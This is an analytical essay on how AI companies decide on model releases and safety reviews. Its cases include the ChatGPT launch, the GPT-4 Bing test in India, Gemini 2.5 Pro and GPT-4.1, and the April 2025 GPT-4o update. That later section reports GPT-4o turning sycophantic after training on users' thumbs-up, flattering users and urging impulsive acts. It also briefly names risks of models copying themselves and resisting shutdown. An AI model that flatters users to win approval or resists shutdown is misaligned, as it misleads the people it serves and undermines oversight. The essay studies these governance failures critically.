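OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Altman's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, contained little more than the address and an invitation to try talking to ChatGPT.

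Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had joined the board in late 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the story under oath in a recorded deposition, which *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) covered from the courtroom. Toner said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the directors knowing little. She had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

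Two other directors support her. Shivon Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the directors beforehand was one of the incidents that led them to fire him in November 2023. That passage, published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), consists of a lawyer's questions and McCauley's short answers, mostly "Yes", so it is better evidence of what the directors held against Altman than of exactly what he did.

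The directors were familiar with the technology and heard about some releases in advance. Toner recalled that they had watched a demonstration of GPT-4, the stronger model then in preparation, in the summer of 2022. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed them about a plan to publish a language model that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability or somebody else did. He added that they would discuss open-source strategy at their next meeting. The planned model was fairly weak, roughly as capable as the two-year-old GPT-3. By their own account, the directors had no advance word of ChatGPT, which the company released within two months of that email and which made it famous.

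The two releases probably looked very different from inside OpenAI. A company cannot take back a model it has published for others to run on their own machines, so the plan to publish one raised an obvious question of strategy. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own servers, and the company could switch it off. OpenAI called it a research preview. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and outside developers could already build on models from that series. The new parts were mainly further training for conversation and a free web page where anybody could type. If the working rule at OpenAI was that directors should hear about important new models, an executive could sincerely think that ChatGPT wasn't one.

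On this reading, the label "research preview" served as an informal trigger definition. It describes what the developer expects to learn from a launch, but directors of a charity that existed to make AI safe and beneficial had more reason to ask how many people would use the product, what for, and how competitors would respond. A million people signed up within five days. It seems unfair to expect Altman to have foreseen that, but Toner's complaint doesn't depend on it, since a short email to the directors would have been appropriate even for a much smaller product.

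OpenAI may also have kept quiet so that its directors couldn't ask for a delay. It had begun negotiating a $10 billion investment with Microsoft that summer, and Musk's lawyers asserted in a filing that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue first. A popular product would help OpenAI reach that figure, and a delay would get in the way. But a filing by one side's lawyers is weak evidence, and this one suggests only a motive for launching quickly, not that anybody kept quiet to avoid the directors.

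OpenAI's board controlled the subsidiary, so on paper it could have told Altman to delay the launch of ChatGPT. But without notice, it could only react after the launch. Refusing before 30 November would have kept an unknown product from launching, but a week later it would have meant taking a hugely popular one away from its users.

### GPT-4 in India

The second episode involved the Deployment Safety Board, whose whole job was to review releases. In late 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version of it on Bing users in India. That board had not yet assessed the model. Toner testified that she learned only later that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval, and McCauley named Altman's failure to disclose the test among the reasons for firing him.

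Microsoft didn't need a clever definition to get past the safety board here. It had both the model and Bing, so it could start the test without the board's approval. The approval requirement was a promise between two companies that neither would release a risky model until the board had reviewed it. Such a promise can work well for years, but a partner in a hurry can break it, and the board may be the last to know. Toner said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, but at her deposition she still worried about its "fragility".

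Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. She told the court that the model in the Indian test posed little risk in itself. She was concerned about the precedent, because the company would need dependable procedures by the time its models became more dangerous. I put more weight on this than on the other testimony about India because Campbell conceded the point that hurt her side's case.

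Skipping the review of a harmless model has no visible consequences, which makes it easier to skip the next review. It is also reasonable to worry that staff will start looking for exemptions if a panel insists on reviewing releases that everyone thinks are harmless.

The directors also had to decide what OpenAI should do about a partner that had ignored the agreed procedure for the test. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that they learned of the matter by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. The jury never received that article because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded it as hearsay, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it. Her own answer about the Indian test did not rely on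 the article.

A separate dispute from the same winter concerned three additions to GPT-4. According to McCauley, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all three, and this too contributed to his dismissal. In the *Journal*'s account, Toner asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one. A wrong report of this sort disables two checks, because the reviewers have not looked at the feature and the directors don't ask about it, thinking the reviewers have. Any director could have asked for proof as Toner did, but most people don't ask a chief executive to prove a routine statement.

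### GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023

A year later, the disagreement was over whether a model needed review at all. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No".

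According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went to the safety board. Peters does not name the model, but Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley said that the directors had seen screenshots of Altman's statement about the legal department.

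Toner's testimony seems to contradict the end of this story. According to Local News Matters, she testified that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a safety board review and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put the same version to an expert witness. Both accounts could be true if the safety board reviewed the model only after the launch, or Toner may never have learned what Murati did. Murati is the better witness on this point because she was describing her own action. The safety board's dated minutes would show whether and when it reviewed the model.

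Altman's reported statement would have been an effective way to close the question, whether or not he believed it. Few employees would ask the lawyers whether the chief executive had described their view correctly. Murati was senior enough to call Kwon and compare accounts. A junior engineer with the same doubts would probably have let the matter drop, and nobody would have heard of it. If the legal department had to send any such exemption directly to the reviewers in writing, staff would not have to choose between trusting their boss and checking up on him.

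### The witnesses, the replies and the verdict

Every important witness had something at stake. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) noted that Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for his company Neuralink. Musk's lawyers also represented her. After Musk left OpenAI in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay close to its founders to keep information flowing, and by her account he said yes. She testified that she did not discuss her work with him after joining the board. The judge called her relationship with Musk highly relevant to her credibility and to her role as a conduit between him and OpenAI. On the stand she remembered some messages she had not recalled in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer used this against her.

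The account of the ChatGPT launch does not depend on Zilis, since Toner gave it two years before the trial and McCauley confirmed it. But both had voted to fire Altman and lost their seats when he returned, so they had their own decision to defend. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she also criticised how the directors had dismissed Altman and said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which makes it harder to read her evidence as a simple attack. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that a chief executive had skipped a safety review and misreported the need for one. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate this. He charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

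Altman had responded to Toner's podcast in May 2024 by saying he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them. OpenAI's main argument in court was that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). None of these responses explains what happened in India or what Kwon had advised.

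Outside the courtroom, OpenAI had long relied on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company reported that the firm had concluded the directors fired Altman after a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety. That fits some of the testimony, since Toner also described a pattern involving "honesty and candor", but it leaves open whether the safety reviews took place. The jury did not hear the findings, because the judge allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say only that the company had consulted lawyers. Zilis complained that the firm had never told the public what really happened.

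The verdict resolved none of this. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors took less than two hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, and Musk planned to appeal. His two remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so even if he had won, the verdict would not necessarily have established who approved GPT-4 Turbo.

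### Applying the strict definition

In the broad sense, the ChatGPT launch was a nondecision by the directors, although OpenAI's executives did decide to launch. The Indian test was a nondecision by the safety board. Whether GPT-4 Turbo was another depends on whose account one believes. If Murati got the model reviewed in time, it was not, because the question reached the safety board.

Bachrach and Baratz's stricter definition also requires that somebody suppressed a challenge to those in charge. The evidence on ChatGPT falls well short of showing this. Nobody has produced a message in which an executive proposed to keep the directors out of the decision, and the modest label "research preview" could explain why nobody thought to ask them.

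The silence about the Indian test comes closer to meeting the strict definition of a nondecision. Telling the directors would have invited awkward questions about Microsoft and about Altman's supervision of the partnership, so silence protected the people in charge. But the definition also requires that Altman knew about the missed review during that long meeting and withheld it for this reason. McCauley's "Yes" and a newspaper's account of a hallway conversation make that plausible but don't prove it.

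GPT-4 Turbo would fit the strict definition best if Toner's version is correct and Altman knew he was misreporting the lawyers. A false statement would then have kept the model from its reviewers, which is the plainest form of suppression. On Murati's version, the attempt failed. If Altman had misunderstood Kwon, there was no suppression, only a mistake that Murati caught. On the public evidence, therefore, none of the episodes meets the strict definition.

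Toner also described events that bear on motive. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to suggest that one of them, Adam D'Angelo, had too large a conflict of interest to stay. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had earlier agreed to rule out only ties to companies that trained competing frontier models, and Quora didn't train any. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become more active in overseeing the company. She also said that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board, generally proposing people with commercial startup backgrounds instead.

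A chief executive who could choose his directors would have less need to keep individual questions from them. But Wolfinger's objection to the Baltimore study applies here. If unwelcome appointments count as nondecisions, so does almost any success in a dispute over board seats. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the directors argued openly about candidates. These were decisions, or at least fights over decisions. They are evidence about Altman's attitude to the board more than about any particular launch.

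### Who approves a release now

OpenAI has since changed its directors and its structure. In May 2024 the new board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful models, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a launch. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

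In October 2025 the commercial side became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance a stated public purpose against its investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and the committee is part of it. OpenAI negotiated the terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, neither of whom objected to the conversion. On safety and security matters the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, so they may not weigh what a delay would cost shareholders. According to Delaware's letter, the committee may halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

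Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, Altman or somebody he designates accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a launch, so executives still approve launches. The committee can ask for information about that decision, and the board can reverse it, which gives people outside management a veto.

That is a stronger check than the Deployment Safety Board seems to have been in 2022, because the committee has authority over the company that launches the product. Its authority also extends beyond the framework's list of dangers, so in principle it could hold back a model for a fault that no threshold covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases. The doubt is reasonable, because a power to halt releases is weaker than a right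 to approve them. A body that can only halt a release has to learn of it in time and act, or the product goes out without its consent.

OpenAI's directors had the power to stop the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 but were unable to use it. The committee would be in the same position if executives decided a product was too minor to mention. Its members could guard against this by asking for a list of every planned launch, including the previews and updates that staff think need no review.

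## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: when a label decides whether a safety report is due

Previews and updates also complicated public safety reporting in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, to the public three weeks before publishing a model card, and explained the delay by saying the release was "experimental". OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

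Google and OpenAI each used a label to decide whether a safety report was due. Google's criterion was whether a model had left the experimental stage, and OpenAI's was whether it was a frontier model. A model that didn't meet the criterion got no report by default. Whoever classifies a model therefore decides whether the public gets a report, and can do so without considering what readers would have learned from it.

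### Three weeks without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to TIME, the company gave it to all its hundreds of millions of free users within days and wrote on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained that experimental releases put a model out in a limited way so that Google could collect feedback and improve it, and that the company would publish a card at the production launch. But anyone with a free account could already use the model, so the release was hardly limited.

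Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, which it was by then calling a "preview". The card contained five automated safety results, all expressed as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google reported, for example, that violations of the text safety policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but not how common they were before or after. It also listed tests for dangerous abilities without giving the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", Fortune reported. On 28 April, when the public had been using the model for 34 days, Google added a 17-page document, which according to TIME described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

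### What Google had promised

Critics pointed to three voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new public releases within the pledge's scope. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the text, which sets no deadline. That October, Google agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do. In the third pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agreed to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and to explain how outside bodies such as governments took part.

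On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI UK published the letter on their behalf as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories. The signatories argued that Google still had its safety obligations whether or not it called a publicly accessible model experimental. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

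The charge about outside testers is well founded. In April, Google's spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the institute had evaluated the model. In August, Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. The promised explanation therefore came five months late. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls the silence an explicit violation, but accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That distinction seems right, since companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

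It is harder to show that the late card broke a particular promise. Google called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", and a 22-day delay doesn't clearly breach a pledge that had no deadline. But a report published after the launch can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model, and the parliamentarians reasonably asked for a timetable.

They also wanted Google to accept that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". Public access would be a better trigger for a safety report than the label "experimental", because outsiders can check it, whereas Google alone decides whether it is running an experiment. This rule would still leave out models that a developer uses only internally.

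### What OpenAI meant by "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said system cards were the industry's main tool for explaining what tests a company had run, but that publishing them was voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to do so. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

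A month later, OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT, and Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller reason. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) reported him as saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) or ways of interacting with the model, and didn't surpass OpenAI's o3 "in intelligence". He wrote that the safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models. The same day, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, including some for GPT-4.1.

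Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the date of the comparison. The White House pledge covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already released. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 very probably qualifies. If the frontier moves with each release, a developer owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already released. In July 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the wording left out any system that only equalled the best one available. The Seoul definition is somewhat wider, because it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. A model slightly behind the leaders falls outside both. Even if the frontier moves, Heidecke's choice of o3 as the comparison is awkward, because OpenAI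 released o3 two days after GPT-4.1.

Ranking models by ability also reveals little about how well they resist misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists the new results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test on which o3 and GPT-4o mini both did better. Developers building products on GPT-4.1 had good reason to want the StrongReject score at launch. A weaker model that is easy to jailbreak may still be less dangerous than a stronger one that resists, but judging this requires evidence about both ability and resistance, and Heidecke's reasons covered only ability.

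### Tests, reports and decisions

When a report is missing, it helps to ask separately whether the developer ran tests, whether it published the results, and whether anybody decided that no report was needed. Only the second is easy to check from outside. The dates can be compared with those of three other releases. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5, a large model, as a "research preview", and its Deep Research tool searches the web and writes up its findings. Grok 4 was the main model of Elon Musk's company xAI in the summer of 2025.

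| Release | Made available | First safety report | Developer's label or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | "Research preview" |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | OpenAI said it had done rigorous testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | "Experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card at launch; some test scores on 14 May | "Not a frontier model" |
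| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None yet in late August, TIME reported | TIME gives none |

The first row shows that a preview label need not delay a safety report. OpenAI (2025) dated its GPT-4.5 system card to the day of the release and described extensive safety evaluations before deployment. OpenAI could give a preview a full report and a finished product such as GPT-4.1 none because it based that decision on a model's ability, whereas Google based it on the model's stage of development.

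None of the gaps in the table proves that a developer skipped its tests. Google said twice in early April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the card partly supports this. Its benchmark scores came from the experimental March version, but the card is for the preview, so its statement that safety evaluations took place "prior to release" could mean before the April version. OpenAI's published scores show that it had tested GPT-4.1 by mid-May, but not when. The missing report for Grok 4 doesn't settle whether xAI tested the model, since xAI could have tested it thoroughly without publishing the results.

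There is even less evidence about who decided against a report. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the launch was formally decided. It is unknown whether anyone asked the council to approve a launch without a card, and under Google's usual practice nobody would have needed to. Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. If the council never considered the matter, the missing card was a nondecision in the broad sense and an example of exclusion by rule.

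Calling it suppression would require evidence that Google chose the word "experimental" to avoid a report. No such evidence has appeared, and Google had used the label before. Someone at OpenAI had evidently decided against a system card for GPT-4.1 by 15 April, when the spokesperson announced that there would be none. Under Bachrach and Baratz's original distinction, that is a decision not to act, however weak the reasons for it.

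### The case for leaving minor versions out

Developers do need some way to limit reviews. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised the day after it launched GPT-4.1, explains that improved methods allow it to release better models more often. OpenAI therefore wanted tests it could run quickly on many models, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still worked.

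The pace of releases has since increased. Google DeepMind's list *Model cards* has separate entries for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, last updated on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If those dates are close to the releases, new versions came out about three weeks apart. A six-week review of one version would not finish before the next was ready. Reviewers who had to study every small change in full would also have less time for the important ones. Environmental agencies exempt routine projects from full review for much the same reason.

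This argument doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google presented the model as its best and as ahead of its rivals, so nobody could have called it a minor version. Its label described how finished the product was, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do before it was finished. Google also advertised the preview with the experimental version's benchmark scores, so it treated the two as similar enough for that purpose.

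GPT-4.1 is a better candidate for a light review, since OpenAI already had a stronger model and Heidecke was right that GPT-4.1 gave users no new way to interact with it. But it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and OpenAI reported that human graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI should have published a few pages on what it tested and found, even if a change of that size may not require weeks of new research into biological weapons. The scores it put on its hub a month later would have filled much of those pages.

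The workload argument supports shorter reviews for smaller changes, but it does little to justify publishing nothing, especially when the developer has already run the tests and only has to write up the results.

### Previews and small versions in late 2026

Google and OpenAI have both moved towards short documents for small changes. The Google DeepMind list, as of late November 2026, includes cards for the successive Flash models and for cheaper "Flash-Lite" versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, it published an addendum to the earlier system card. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were largely the same, so the addendum mainly gave new results on its standard safety tests. These now included tests for signs of psychosis or mania in users and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models, including a "mini"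 version that OpenAI planned to make the default for free users.

An addendum still depends on someone judging that the new version is close enough to the old one. If that judgement is wrong, the developer may repeat its standard tests and miss a new fault. But the developer has at least published its claim that little has changed, along with some figures, and outsiders can check that claim by testing the new model.

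OpenAI has also adopted triggers set by law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models covered by California's and the European Union's AI laws, which define coverage partly by the computing power used in training. Before deployment, a covered model goes through tests, and OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that judgement out of date. A developer has less freedom to reclassify a model under a computing threshold than under a word like "frontier", although computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

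Google's treatment of experimental models is less clear. Its list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote still explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only". For the other models, the list gives only the date of the latest card or update, so readers can't tell from it whether users had a card on the first day.

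## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a known risk that no test could block

Ten days after launching GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

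Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most of what is known about the launch review comes from a longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday. Sycophancy is the technical term for telling users what they want to hear. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

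### Training on users' approval

OpenAI shapes a chat model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The relative weight OpenAI gives each signal largely determines how the model behaves.

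The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

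### What could stop the launch

OpenAI's account describes a review with several stages, and only some of them could block a release.

| Stage | What it examined | Power over the launch | Outcome in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | A guide to how useful the model would be | Generally good |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Advice | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
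| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do; also answers on suicide and health | Blocking | OpenAI reports no failure |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked | Not reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers, and attempts by testers to make the model misbehave | Only for possible frontier models or, in the case of red teaming, risky new products as well | Not reported |
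| Small user trial (A/B test) | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Evidence for the final choice | Users liked the model |

Staff monitor the result of a tracked test, but they can launch the model whatever the result is. Before April 2025, even a model that invented facts more often than its predecessor could still have passed its review. OpenAI had neither a tracked test for sycophancy nor one that could block a launch.

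### The question nobody had to answer

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company had explicitly discouraged it in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act. Its researchers were also studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but none of their work had become part of the launch process. Whoever approved the update therefore never had to say how much flattery was acceptable, which looks like a nondecision.

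People at OpenAI knew of the risk and the company could have measured it, so this wasn't plain oversight. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on one too but had not finished it.

The gap followed fairly directly from what OpenAI chose to measure. Its blocking tests mainly covered malicious use, which doesn't include a chatbot over-praising a lonely person, and its measures of usefulness favored such praise. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. The A/B test then in effect measured whether users approved of a model that OpenAI had trained to win their approval. Users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day, four employees told the Times, and by that spring the return rate had become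 an important measure of success at ChatGPT.

That pattern is closest to exclusion by rule, although OpenAI had no written rule against testing for flattery. It would have been suppression if someone had held back the unfinished test to protect usage figures, but no evidence of that has come out. The missing test was therefore a nondecision only in the broad sense.

### The question OpenAI did answer

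The second event was an open decision. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the candidate version, called HH internally, and thought it felt wrong. OpenAI then had to choose between the team's impressions and the favourable results from users. It launched HH, and a week later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion stayed in the channel and the people approving the launch heard only that the model felt off. If they were told about the sycophancy, they knowingly accepted the risk, and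 the lack of a test for it matters less.

The lack of a sycophancy test affected the decision. OpenAI recalls asking whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That framing strongly favored release. If the launch form had required an assessment of sycophancy, the testers' remarks would have been the best available evidence, and the good scores would have been irrelevant. The list of existing tests shaped the question OpenAI considered, which is a kind of agenda control that nobody needed to exercise on purpose.

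OpenAI's choice was understandable at the time, because it would release few updates if one uneasy tester could stop them. But OpenAI employed this team to notice such changes, and the figures it trusted over the team's opinion measured popularity. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgment.

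The rollback had a similar weakness. OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as more balanced, but GG dated from late March, and Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding by going back further. Its launch process had no sycophancy test, so the company had no established way to check how much better GG was. HH was in general use for about four days, much less time than GG, so it can have played a part in only a few of the nearly 50 cases the Times found of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

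### The incentive not to measure

A blocking test burdens the team whose work it may block. Suppose a team releases five updates a year, roughly GPT-4o's pace, and a new test would delay one of them by three weeks. If that update would have brought more users back each day, the team also loses that gain. Most of the benefit goes to users, who never learn that they avoided a bad update.

A tracked test doesn't delay the update, but it leaves a bad score on file that a journalist or a court may later read. Without any test, the update goes out on schedule and nobody has to defend a score. So a promise to block launches on bad results can discourage staff from testing, much as the cautious safety committee in the earlier example discouraged a manager from consulting it.

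We don't know whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way. A more innocent explanation is that such behaviour is hard to measure. When OpenAI later asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). People must disagree about sycophancy in a similar way, since a compliment is sometimes deserved. But OpenAI published sycophancy scores for a new model on 7 August 2025, little more than three months after the rollback. The difficulty of measurement can't have been the main obstacle if the company overcame it that quickly once it had a reason to.

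Companies also have incentives to measure such faults, because a public rollback is embarrassing and a good test helps to train a better model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. These incentives are strongest for faults that users notice within a weekend, and much weaker for harm that builds up over months in private conversations, where nobody can easily connect it to a particular update.

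### Persuasion leaves the list

On 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion, another kind of influence over users, from its most demanding tests. The framework's first version, labelled Beta, had tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion.

OpenAI would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. To count as severe, a harm had to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without going through them one by one, and argued that many of the dangers of persuasion needed solutions at the level of society. It said in *Our updated Preparedness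 Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Most of these measures take effect after release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs", and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and other think tanks, objected that persuasion could be an existential danger to some people, such as children or those who know little about AI, even if it was not catastrophic for society. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as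 their models came closer to posing it.

An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended the change. He considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. This is a fair reason for not setting a precise threshold but a poor one for dropping the subject, because OpenAI created a list of Research Categories in the same framework for risks it could not yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear weapons to that list, along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It did not move persuasion there, although it said it would go on studying it elsewhere.

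Requiring a risk to be measurable before OpenAI tracks it adds to the incentive problem. A risk without a good test goes untracked, and as long as it is untracked, OpenAI can launch a model without developing that test. The Research Categories offer a way out of this circle for the risks that OpenAI places in them.

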